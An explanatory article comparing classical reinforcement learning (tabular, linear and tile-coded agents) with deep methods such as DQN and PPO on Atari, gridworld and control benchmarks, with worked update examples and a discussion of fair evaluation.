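# Can classical reinforcement learning match deep reinforcement learning on benchmark games, and how can that be tested fairly?

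## What are classical methods, deep agents and benchmark games?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that measures how well it went, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a higher total over time. Games are convenient for testing because scoring is built in and a program can lose many times without harm. Until about 2013, researchers mostly stored what a program had learned in a table or in a weighted sum of measurements chosen beforehand by a person. Then the company DeepMind trained neural networks to play Atari video games from the screen image, and most of the field switched to neural networks.

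The scores alone don't show how much the networks contributed. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) objected in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* that DeepMind had compared its Atari agent with simpler programs trained on far less data. A fairer comparison might give a different result, and judging one requires knowing some terms.

### States, values and errors

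The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state* (the information it has about its situation) and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*.

Sutton and Barto's (2018) standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, separates reward from *value*. Reward measures what is immediately good, while the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value if good states usually follow it. Most of the algorithms below estimate an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The agent usually multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step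 of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

The textbook's opening example is noughts and crosses. The agent keeps a table with its current estimate of the chance of winning from every board position, starting all undecided positions at 0.5. After most moves, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards the estimate for the later one. Over many games, high estimates spread back from winning positions to the positions that lead to them, so the agent can learn without being told which move won the game.

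The gap between an estimate and the better-informed estimate one step later is the *temporal-difference error*. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain and expects another 35 minutes, which makes 40 in all. Her first guess was apparently 10 minutes short, and she can correct it on the spot without waiting until she gets home. For action values the error, written δ, is

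δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ the next action.

### Two update rules

Sarsa takes its name from the five things in that formula: state, action, reward, state, action. It nudges the old estimate by a small fraction α of the error, the *step size*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning changes one term. It uses the best action value available in the next state, whichever action the agent really takes there:

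Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

with the maximum running over all actions b. The difference can alter behaviour a good deal. In one of Sutton and Barto's grid puzzles the shortest route runs along a cliff edge, each step costs 1 point and a fall costs 100. Both agents move at random a tenth of the time in order to explore. Q-learning learned the values of the cliff-edge route and kept falling off because of its own random moves. Sarsa, which counts those moves in its estimates, settled on a longer path inland and collected more reward during training.

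Sarsa(λ) adds a memory, so that one surprise also corrects the steps that led up to it. In the general form that Liang and colleagues give, with w for the list of adjustable weights:

e ← γλe + ∇Q(s, a)

w ← w + αδe

The gradient, ∇Q(s, a), lists how strongly each weight affects the current estimate. The *eligibility trace*, e, combines the current gradient with a fading record of earlier ones. When λ is 0, the correction applies only to the current step, and values nearer 1 spread it further back over earlier steps.

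### One update by hand

Imagine a Space Invaders agent with three features, each of them 1 or 0 for a given screen and move. *Aim* is 1 if the move lines the ship up with an alien, *dodge* if it takes the ship clear of a bullet, *cover* if it keeps the ship beneath a shield. Their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The agent makes a move with aim and cover switched on, so its estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. It hits something and receives a reward of 1. The next move it chooses has dodge and cover switched on and is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. With γ at 0.8,

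δ = 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.6

so things went better than expected. Suppose that on the step before, the first of the game, dodge was the only active feature, and that λ is 0.5. Dodge then keeps a trace of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while aim and cover each have a trace of 1. With α at 0.1 the weights rise by 0.06, 0.024 and 0.06, to 0.56, 0.224 and 0.36. The estimate for the move just made climbs from 0.8 to 0.92.

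The estimate for the *next* move has climbed as well, from 0.5 to 0.584, before the agent has seen what that move brings. It shares features with moves that went well. Such spillover is called generalisation, and it is both the reason to use features and the main way they go wrong. (Q-learning would have looked for the best next move on offer. If one existed with all three features on, worth 1.0, the error would have been 1.0 instead of 0.6.)

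With a table, the same experience still gives an error of 0.6, but the update changes only two entries. The entry for this state and action rises from 0.8 to 0.86, and the entry for the previous step rises by 0.024. A table is a special case of the linear method, with one feature for each state–action pair that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

Training a neural network uses the same error, r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), and also steps along the gradient, but the gradient differs. In the linear case, it is the fixed list of features. In a network with several layers, the effect of each weight depends on many of the others, so an update changes the features as well as the weights on them. This flexibility comes with weaker theoretical guarantees. Sutton and Barto note that almost all useful convergence results concern linear or simpler methods, although even linear Q-learning can diverge.

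Linear agents are less limited than the name suggests, because their features need not be linear in the pixels. A weighted sum cannot express that one feature is good only when another is absent. In pole balancing, for example, fast rotation is bad if the pole is leaning that way and good if it is swinging back upright. But the designer can add a feature for the combination. One early Atari feature set, Basic, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records whether each of 128 colours appears in each tile, giving 28,672 features. Later sets such as Blob-PROST add the relative positions of coloured shapes.

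### DQN and PPO

DQN, the Deep Q-Network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) fed it the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The network processed them with convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image, and a further layer, then output one value for each action. The agent also stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it, a technique called experience replay. A 2015 version enlarged the network and, to stabilize training, computed the targets with a second copy that updated less often.

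The number of weights in an agent is a poor guide to how simple it is. The 2013 network had about 680,000 weights for a game with 18 actions, calculated from the layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give. A linear agent with the Basic features and a separate set of weights for each action has 516,096 for the same game.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) dates from 2017 and is often the deep method that more recent comparisons test against classical ones. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places it among the policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, which adjust the policy directly. One network output gives a probability for each action, and another predicts value. After a batch of play, PPO makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities.

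### Where the boundary runs

People who compare "classical" with "deep" methods do not always mean the same contrast. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates its two families by approximation architecture, update rule and the object learned. An agent can be classical in some of these respects and deep in others. For example, the teaching library *rl_rob* (2026) offers Sarsa with either a table or a neural network through the same interface, and the network version is classical only in its update rule.

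Random search over linear policies is the opposite case, with a simple representation but no value estimates or temporal-difference error. The agent multiplies its observations by weights to get an action directly. The search perturbs the weights, plays some games and moves the weights towards whatever scored better. Sutton and Barto leave the related evolutionary methods out of their book because, they argue, these methods ignore what happens *during* a game and credit a win to the whole policy, including moves that were never played.

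The comparisons below group agents by representation, because the dispute is over whether a game-playing agent has to learn its own features, and only the representation bears directly on that. Tables, linear value functions and linear policies all count as classical, however their weights were set. So do n-tuple networks, which despite the name are lookup tables whose entries the program adds together. An agent with a multi-layer network counts as deep even when it learns by Sarsa. The drawback is that a win for a classical agent may not be evidence for a classical learning algorithm such as Sarsa. A win for random search, for example, is evidence only that a linear policy can be good enough.

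*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different definition, calling agents "deep" if their approximators are neural networks, regardless of the number of layers. That would include TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s whose network had a single hidden layer. Because TD-Gammon learned its own features, it is closer to the deep agents than to the linear ones. Some authors doubt that classical methods merit a serious comparison. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls linear policies "mainly of educational interest" because they can express so little. This is a prediction about results that experiments can test.

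### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, into test problems. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, with results on 55 games. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to people and built by someone other than the researchers, so that nobody could design a test to favor a particular method.

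The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high in 128 colours, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is normally the change in the game's score. The console runs at 60 frames a second, but agents hold each action for several frames, which is called frame skipping. Bellemare and colleagues' agents acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times a second. A table with a separate entry for each state is infeasible because the console's 1,024 bits of memory allow up to 2 to the power 1,024 states, and an agent could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

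Researchers measure training in frames. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe 200 million frames as the usual budget, a convention that dates from the 2015 DQN results. This is about 38 days of continuous play, or 40 to 50 million decisions if the agent chooses an action every five or four frames, as is common. They also recommended "sticky actions", which make the controls slightly unreliable.

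The other test beds vary widely in size. Gridworlds have a few dozen squares; *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) uses one of them, FrozenLake, as its small problem and Atari's Breakout as a large one. Control tasks ask the agent to balance a pole on a cart, rock an underpowered car up a hill or make a simulated body walk. The important board and puzzle games here are backgammon and the sliding-tile game 2048. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) also lists checkers, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft among reinforcement learning's celebrated successes.

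### Putting scores on one scale

A thousand points is a fortune in one Atari game and small change in another. Bellemare and colleagues therefore rescale each score between two reference points, and the usual choice since then has been random play at the bottom and a human tester at the top:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

For Space Invaders, the 2015 DQN article reported scores of 148 for random play and 1,652 for its human tester, a gap of 1,504 points. After 200 million frames, Machado and colleagues' linear agent, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, averaged 759.7. That is 611.7 points above random play, or about 41% of the gap. Their DQN averaged 823.6, or about 45% of the way from random to human play.

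These percentages depend heavily on which human player sets the reference score. The 2013 DQN paper used an expert who scored 3,690 at Space Invaders, with random play at 179, and on that scale the same two agents drop to about 17% and 18%. The difference is larger at Seaquest, where Bellemare and colleagues' tester, who had never played an Atari game, averaged 156 points and the 2013 expert reached 28,010. A linear agent's 1,403 points is roughly 2,700% of human level measured against the beginner and under 5% measured against the expert. Bellemare and colleagues had warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that they bring knowledge no program starts with. The scale is adequate for comparing two agents if both use the same references, but it is a weak measure of human-level skill.

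### Three meanings of "match"

A claim that a simple agent matched a deep one may refer to final scores, scores after equal experience, or scores after equal computation. The simple agent can match the deep one on one of these measures but not on another.

*Equal final score* means comparing scores only at the end of training. On Space Invaders, the linear agent finished 64 points behind DQN. DQN's five runs had a standard deviation of 335 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

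*Equal score for the same experience* compares the agents after the same number of frames, and whether the classical agent matches the deep one can depend on that number. Machado and colleagues recorded both agents' scores at four points in training. The percentages use the reference scores of 148 and 1,652.

| Frames of Space Invaders | Linear agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 458.2 (20.6%) | 211.6 (4.2%) |
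| 50 million | 582.9 (28.9%) | 686.6 (35.8%) |
| 100 million | 661.6 (34.1%) | 787.2 (42.5%) |
| 200 million | 759.7 (40.7%) | 823.6 (44.9%) |

At 10 million frames, the linear agent's score was more than twice DQN's, but by 50 million it had fallen behind. A researcher who stopped the runs at 10 million would have concluded that the linear agent was clearly better, while one who stopped the same runs at 100 million would have concluded that DQN was modestly better.

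*Equal score for the same computing* takes into account how much arithmetic each agent does. The 2013 DQN network performs about three million multiplications to evaluate one screen, and each learning step processes 32 stored transitions. A linear agent adds up one weight for each active feature and adjusts only the weights with a nonzero eligibility trace, though extracting the richer feature sets from the screen also takes computation. Graphics chips run networks very efficiently, so ranking the same two agents by operation count and by running time can give different results.

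Which meaning matters depends on whether experience or computing is scarcer. Bellemare and colleagues' emulator ran at up to 6,000 frames a second. At that speed, 200 million frames take a little over nine hours, so for Atari the learning usually takes more computing than the playing. For a physical robot, every step takes real time and wears the machine, so an agent that learns from a tenth of the experience may be worth almost any amount of computing.

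## When does a plain table of values beat a neural network?

A table does well when the agent can visit every entry many times, so its success depends largely on the size of the problem. FrozenLake, a standard small example, is a 4 × 4 grid that the agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner without stepping into a hole. It has 16 squares and four moves, so its table has 64 entries. The Atari console, by comparison, has an upper limit of 2 to the power 1,024 states, a number with 309 digits.

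The number of states matters because a plain table does not generalise between them. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, an agent with a table may learn to avoid the cars in one lane and still have no values for the next. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* uses this example and cites a theoretical result about the reward an agent loses while it learns. In the worst case, this loss grows at least as fast as √(HSAT), where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of experience. Quadrupling the number of states therefore doubles this lower bound.

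An agent on FrozenLake has little need to guess at squares it hasn't tried, because in 50,000 steps it updates each of the table's 64 entries about 780 times on average. *DeeP-Mod* (2025) lists the values that tabular Q-learning reached there: 10 at the goal, 9 one move away, then 8.1, 7.29 and so on down to 5.31 at the start, six moves from the goal. Each value is 0.9 times the next one along the path, as discounting requires. A neural network trained on the same lake came within 0.22 of the table on every square. Networks can therefore represent these values, but they don't always learn them quickly or reliably.

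### FrozenLake and Breakout

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* introduced the Pharos software library and used it to run tabular Q-learning and DQN on four kinds of game: plain grids and FrozenLake, which had fewer than 100 states, and simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, which had millions. DQN trained for 50,000 steps on the small games and 600,000 on the large ones, with five random seeds and with settings tuned for each kind of game. The paper measured cumulative regret, the total reward lost during training compared with perfect play.

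Tabular Q-learning did significantly better than DQN on the small games. DQN did better on the large ones, and tabular Q-learning failed to solve Breakout in the time allowed. That failure was almost inevitable, because in 600,000 steps the agent could visit at most 600,000 of the game's several million states.

The FrozenLake result is harder to interpret, because the table and the network did not always see the same thing. A table looks up the number of the current state, so its agent always knows exactly which square it is on. DQN saw either an image of the lake or a short vector of numbers describing the state. These are the average returns that the Pharos study reports for DQN, and for PPO as a check, in versions of the games without added randomness:

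| Game | DQN, image | DQN, vector | PPO, image | PPO, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, 12 high, 10 columns | 49.84 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 3.50 |

DQN never found the optimal policy on FrozenLake when it learned from images. But the image agent had to learn both how to locate itself and where to go, while the tabular agent had to learn only where to go. The agent that received vectors instead of images is a fairer comparison, and it nearly always reached the goal. Its regret on FrozenLake was still high, which suggests that it learned slowly. The size of the table's lead is hard to judge because the study shows the table's results only as curves.

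On Breakout, DQN scored higher from images than from vectors, so images are not always the harder input. The study's tentative explanation is that networks tend to learn smooth functions, which suit a picture better than a long list of bricks and coordinates.

### A problem with four entries

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the two methods on a problem where perception plays no part. A bus engine has low or high mileage, and each period its manager keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and brings back low mileage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to keep at low mileage and replace at high mileage, which gives two equations:

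V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(low) + 0.5 V(high)]

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 V(low)

The solution is 5.3448 for low mileage and 4.3103 for high. With the right answer in hand, the survey could measure how far each algorithm ended up from it, over 10 seeds:

| | Steps | Estimate, low | Estimate, high | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 50,000 | 5.3296 | 4.2928 | 0.0216 |
| DQN | 40,000 | 5.3852 | 4.3333 | 0.0821 |

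The two estimates are averages over the seeds. The error column shows the larger of the two states' errors in each seed, averaged over the seeds. DQN's average estimates look more accurate than its error column indicates because estimates that were too high in some seeds partly cancel estimates that were too low in others.

The Q-learning table's error is about a quarter of DQN's, and with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.012, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Q-learning had 25% more steps, but if error shrinks with the square root of the data, as it often does, the extra steps would reduce the error by only about a tenth.

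The column measures the accuracy of the values, though, not the quality of the decisions. The better action is worth 1.03 more than the worse one at low mileage and 0.23 more at high mileage, so errors of this size would rarely change the choice. DQN might well have tied if it had been scored by the money it earned.

### Cutting a continuous problem into boxes

CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot have continuous states, so a table works only after each state variable is divided into ranges, which is called discretisation. CartPole has four variables: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It is an easy problem, and a weighted sum of these four numbers can balance the pole. *Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms applied to the Cart-Pole Problem* (Nagendra, Podila and colleagues, 2018) used six ranges for the angle and three for each of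 the other variables. This gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations, and the table has 324 entries because the cart can be pushed left or right in each one.

The number of visits an entry needs depends on the step size. At a step size of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error if the target doesn't change. Since 0.9 to the power 44 is about 0.01, 44 visits leave about 1% of the original error. The table below applies that figure to four published grids, at CartPole's usual 50 decisions a second. The 72-box grid comes from *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the 324-box grid from Nagendra and colleagues, and the largest from *Leveraging the Variance of Return Sequences for Exploration Policy* (2020), where the agent can also choose to do nothing.

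| Boxes | Actions | Entries | Updates at 44 per entry | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2 | 144 | 6,336 | 2 minutes |
| 162 | 2 | 324 | 14,256 | 5 minutes |
| 324 | 2 | 648 | 28,512 | 10 minutes |
| 18,432 | 3 | 55,296 | 2,433,024 | 13.5 hours |

Real training takes longer, because the targets move as neighbouring estimates change and the agent visits some boxes far more than others. Coarse grids are quick to fill but group different states together. In the 162-box version, a pole leaning 1.5 degrees and one leaning 5.5 degrees share an entry if the other readings match.

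Every extra reading multiplies the number of boxes. MountainCar has two readings, position and velocity, and *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divided them into a 40 × 40 grid. With three actions per box, the table has 4,800 entries. Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end up to a given height, has six readings in the usual software. Dividing each into 40 ranges would give about 4.1 billion boxes.

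Tile coding softens this trade-off by laying several coarse grids over the same space, each slightly shifted. *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three 4 × 4 grids cover a square. Any point falls in one tile of each grid, so 3 of the 48 features are active, and the value estimate is the sum of their weights. Nearby points share most of their tiles and distant points share none, so learning about one point changes the estimates only for points near it. This is a linear method, although it amounts to adding together three small tables. Researchers still use tile coding. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), for example, tests its algorithm on CartPole with four tiles per dimension.

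### Tile coding against DQN

Not all published results on these control tasks favour the simpler method. *Balancing a CartPole System with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, found DQN considerably faster than standard Q-learning. But a table's speed depends heavily on the grid, so a single comparison like this is weak evidence about which method is faster.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) provide much stronger evidence in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two linear agents using tile coding, one with Q-learning and one with a variant of Sarsa, against DQN and DeepQ, a close relative of DQN with a different loss function. The six tasks were CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, Lunar Lander and two small grid-like worlds. Most runs lasted 200,000 steps, and they ran every agent 250 times on every task with every combination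 of settings. Each agent then had to use one combination for all six tasks.

The two linear agents ranked highest, with the Sarsa variant first and tile-coded Q-learning second. The deep agents followed, with DeepQ third and DQN fourth. Patterson and colleagues drew 10,000 simulated experiments from their data, and all of them produced the same ranking. On the same type of processor, a run took 2 minutes for a linear agent and 20 minutes for a deep one.

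Tile coding ranked first overall, but not necessarily on every task. The choice of tasks also helped it. According to the researchers, Lunar Lander has too many readings for tile coding to represent well, and Acrobot's readings are also difficult, but the other four tasks have few enough to suit it. A suite consisting mostly of tasks like Lunar Lander might have produced a different winner. The researchers also had 72 combinations of settings to choose from for the linear agents, compared with 48 for the deep ones.

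The way of combining scores matters too. Patterson and colleagues scored each result by the share of all results on that task that it beat, adapting a method from Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. *Position* (2024) ranked eight of Jordan and colleagues' algorithms, including PPO, under two such methods. A Sarsa(λ) agent with an adaptive step size came first under one and second under the other, but a Q-learning agent fell from second to eighth. (PPO can run on fixed features as well as on a network, so its presence does not by itself make this a test of deep learning.)

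### Why networks struggle on small problems

An average score can hide how a network fails. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on CartPole 250 times with the default settings of a popular software library. About 70% of the runs clustered around a score of 20, no better than random play, and the other 30% around 250. Such a mixture averages roughly 90, which hardly any run scored.

One cause is interference, in which learning about one state spoils the estimates for others. In MountainCar, a car with just enough speed to clear the hill is a few steps from the goal, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and build up speed again. The two states have nearly identical inputs but very different values. In the type of network that Ghiassian and colleagues studied, each unit in the first layer responds to everything on one side of a line through the space of inputs. A correction for the fast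 car therefore also shifts the estimates for the slow one and for many more distant states.

One experiment tested this explanation by changing only the inputs to five kinds of network agent. Each agent was trained on MountainCar and Acrobot with raw, discretised or tile-coded readings, 30 times per setting. The discretised and tile-coded inputs never made performance worse and often made learning much faster. *Two geometric input transformation methods for fast online reinforcement learning* (2018) reports cases in which interference stopped a network from learning at all.

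A game with more inputs is not necessarily harder for an ordinary DQN. In *Beyond ReLU* (2025), an ordinary DQN needed more than 1,600 episodes to solve MountainCar, while a version built on Chebyshev polynomials, a fixed family of curves, needed fewer than 600. On Acrobot, which has three times as many inputs, the two finished with nearly equal scores, −86.0 and −85.5.

DQN's remedies for interference can be a poor fit for a small problem. On Atari it kept the last million transitions for replay and refreshed its target network, the second copy that supplies the targets, every 10,000 steps. An agent trained with those settings on FrozenLake for 50,000 steps would never discard a transition, so at the end it would still be replaying its first random moves as often as its latest ones. The infrequent refreshes would do more harm. Until the first refresh, only moves directly into the goal can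 acquire the right value, and each refresh extends this by one move. Without generalisation between squares, the goal's value would begin to reach the start, six moves away, only at step 50,000, when training ends. For their tasks, Patterson and colleagues stored only 2,000 or 4,000 transitions and refreshed the target network every 1, 8 or 32 steps.

The remaining difficulty is bootstrapping, the practice of correcting one estimate by means of another. A small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how it can go wrong. Two states share a single weight w, and their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, all rewards are zero, and so both true values are zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an update from the first state gives

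w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

Each such update increases the estimate by 8%, so if w starts at 10, it reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. If the second state ends the game, an update from there multiplies w by 0.6, so w shrinks overall when the agent updates both states equally often. But w grows without limit when the training data contain too few updates from the second state, which can happen when an agent learns about one policy from data produced by another.

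*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that learning can diverge when an agent combines bootstrapping, data from a different policy and estimates that share weights. DQN combines all three, as does Q-learning with tile coding. A plain table has no shared weights, so each of the two states would have its own entry. The second state's entry would settle at zero, and the first state's would then fall toward zero too.

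## Can linear methods play Atari as well as DQN did?

A classical agent's score on Atari depends heavily on the quality of the features it is given. In 2013 the available features were poor, and DQN won easily. Two years later Liang and colleagues designed a much better set by imitating parts of DQN's network. With those features, a linear agent beat DQN's published score on a little under half the games. In a later re-run under equal rules, each agent won about half the games.

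### The features of 2013

Bellemare and colleagues trained Sarsa(λ) agents on five feature sets. The simplest, Basic, has 28,672 features, one for each combination of tile and colour. BASS adds pairs of features, so an agent can learn that a green shape in one tile and a red shape in another matter together. Pairing all the Basic features would give about 411 million combinations, so BASS reduces the palette from 128 colours to 8. That leaves 1,792 single features and about 1.6 million pairs.

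DISCO detects objects. Before training, it scans 36,000 sample screens for moving shapes and sorts the shapes into at most ten classes, such as the cars and the chicken in Freeway. During play, it records the positions and velocities of the objects it recognises. LSH, short for locality-sensitive hashing, encodes the screen image without detecting objects. It maps 1,000 random bits of the image to one of 50 codes and repeats this 2,000 times with different bits, so screens that look alike tend to share features. The fifth set, RAM, uses the bits of the console's memory, singly and in pairs, instead of the screen.

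Each agent practised for 5,000 games of up to five minutes and then played 500 more with learning switched off. Bellemare and colleagues averaged 30 such runs. No set did well in every game. In Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21 points, the best set lost by 19. In Freeway, the best learner scored 19.1, less than the 21 scored by a policy that never changed its joystick position. DISCO did reasonably on the five games that the researchers used for development but badly on the other 50. BASS did best overall. RAM did not beat it, although the console's memory holds the complete state of the game, so the information evidently also had to be in a form that a weighted sum could use.

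DQN then beat the best of these scores on all seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. It won Pong by an average of 20 points and raised the score from 5.2 to 168 on Breakout and from 614 to 1,952 on Q\*bert. It also beat an improved linear agent that had a learned map of which parts of the screen the player controls. The 2015 version extended the comparison to 49 games, and a chart in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* compares its score on each game with the best linear learner's.

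The complaint that DQN had far more training data applies better to the 2015 result than to the 2013 one. The linear agents trained for 5,000 games of at most five minutes each. That is at most 90 million frames, less than half of the 200 million that the 2015 DQN received. The 2013 DQN trained for only 10 million frames, a total the linear agents would have reached if their games averaged 33 seconds. They may well have had more experience than the 2013 DQN and still lost badly, so extra data alone cannot explain the gap.

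### Copying the network in three steps

Liang and colleagues suspected that much of the gap came from DQN's architecture. Designers choose a network's architecture before training, and some architectures suit Atari. Machado (2016), one of the researchers, wrote a plain-language account, *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*, which describes the question as how much of DQN's performance came from the features it learned and how much from its architecture. The researchers tried to answer it by building the useful parts of the architecture into fixed features, one at a time, using Sarsa(λ) as the learning rule throughout.

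They first tried to match how DQN handles position. DQN slides small detectors across the whole screen, so its later layers can combine their results into something like "a bullet is near an alien somewhere". By contrast, a BASS feature refers to two particular tiles, so an agent that loses a life to a bullet in one tile learns little about bullets in the next. The new set, B-PROS (Basic Pairwise Relative Offsets in Space), records the offset between two pixels, in tiles, but not their location. For example, one feature switches on when there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen.

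The second addition was information about movement. DQN's four input screens show the direction a ball is moving, which a single screen does not. B-PROST (the T is for time) adds offsets between colours on the current screen and colours on the screen five frames earlier.

Finally, the researchers replaced tiles with objects. DQN's first layer has filters small enough to pick out the small figures in Atari games. A tile feature records that a colour is present but not whether two pixels belong to the same figure. Blob-PROST therefore joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a "blob" and records the offsets between blobs. Atari games often draw one object as several pieces with small gaps, so the program also joins pixels of the same colour that fall within the same 6 × 6 square. A blob's position is the centre of the smallest box around it. Because a screen has far fewer blobs than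 coloured pixels, the researchers could use a finer grid, with blocks 4 pixels wide and 7 high.

### One screen of Pong

Suppose the centre of the agent's green paddle is 142 pixels from the left of the screen and 120 from the top, and the white ball is 102 pixels from the left and 92 from the top. On a grid of blocks 4 pixels wide and 7 pixels high, the paddle is in column 36, row 18, and the ball is in column 26, row 14. This switches on the feature "a white blob is ten blocks left of a green blob and four blocks above it".

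Five frames earlier the ball was at x = 94, y = 85, in column 24, row 13. This switches on another feature, "five frames ago a white blob was two blocks left of where a white blob is now, and one block above", which means the ball is moving right and down, towards the paddle.

If moving the paddle down tends to lead to reward in this situation, Sarsa(λ) raises the weights that these features have for that action. Those weights then apply to every screen with the same offsets, however high or low the ball and paddle are. With Basic features, the agent would have to learn this separately for each part of the screen.

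The size of the set follows from the grid. There are 40 columns, 30 rows and 128 colours, which gives 40 × 30 × 128 = 153,600 features for single blobs. Two blobs can be up to 39 columns apart in either direction and up to 29 rows apart, which makes 79 × 59 = 4,661 offsets. Multiplying by the 128 × 128 ordered pairs of colours gives 76,365,824 features for offsets across time. Offsets within one screen number about half as many, 38,182,976, because "white above green" and "green below white" are the same fact. The total is

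153,600 + 38,182,976 + 76,365,824 = 114,702,400

Almost all of these features are off at any moment. The researchers found as few as 6 blobs on a Pong screen and up to 412 in Battle Zone, a first-person tank game. Six blobs can switch on at most 6 single features, 21 offsets within the screen and 36 across time, or 63 in all. With 412 blobs, the maximum is about 255,000. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which reused Blob-PROST to help agents explore, points out that any one game produces only a small part of the full set over all of training. The agent needs no weights for the rest.

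### What each step gained

Liang and colleagues first tested B-PROS under the 2013 rules, with 5,000 practice games. It beat all four of the older screen-based sets on 41 of 53 games. They then trained each new set for 200 million frames, as DQN had been, and averaged 24 runs. The scores on four games were:

| Game | Best 2013 screen features, 5,000 games | B-PROS, 5,000 games | B-PROS, 200M frames | B-PROST, 200M frames | Blob-PROST, 200M frames |
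|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Q\*bert | 613.5 | 1,099.8 | 3,647.8 | 3,608.7 | 6,946.8 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Asterix | 987.3 | 4,078.7 | 8,194.3 | 8,928.8 | 4,400.8 |

Scores are strictly comparable only within the first two columns or within the last three. In the longer test, each game also began after a random pause and agents had fewer joystick actions, which may be why B-PROS did worse at Breakout despite much more training.

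In Pong, each change to the features improved the agent's score. With relative positions, the agent went from losing heavily to winning narrowly, and once it could also detect movement, its opponent rarely scored. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, detecting movement made no difference, but switching from tiles to blobs nearly doubled the score. The researchers report that the agents with tile features rarely completed the first level, while the blob agent did so consistently. Blobs also tripled the Breakout score, although the 24 runs varied widely, with a median score of 33 and a best of 190.

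In Asterix, blobs halved the score. Liang and colleagues guess that the program merged objects it should have kept apart. More training could not repair such an error because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a linear agent cannot recover information that its features leave out.

The same difference between the steps appears across the 49 games for which DeepMind had published DQN scores. Adding time raised the average score on 40 of them, while adding blobs helped less consistently. Blob-PROST was significantly better than B-PROST on 23 games and significantly worse on 14.

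### Forty-nine games against DQN

The comparison with DQN was uneven. DeepMind had published only one run per game, scored at its best point in training, and Liang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs. They had 24 linear runs per game, scored at the end of training, so they asked how often a linear run would beat the published DQN score.

Averaged over the games, 41% of the linear runs beat DQN. The median of the 24 runs beat DQN on 21 games (43%), and on another three the difference was not significant. If the two agents were equally good, both percentages would be near 50%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the linear agent was competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

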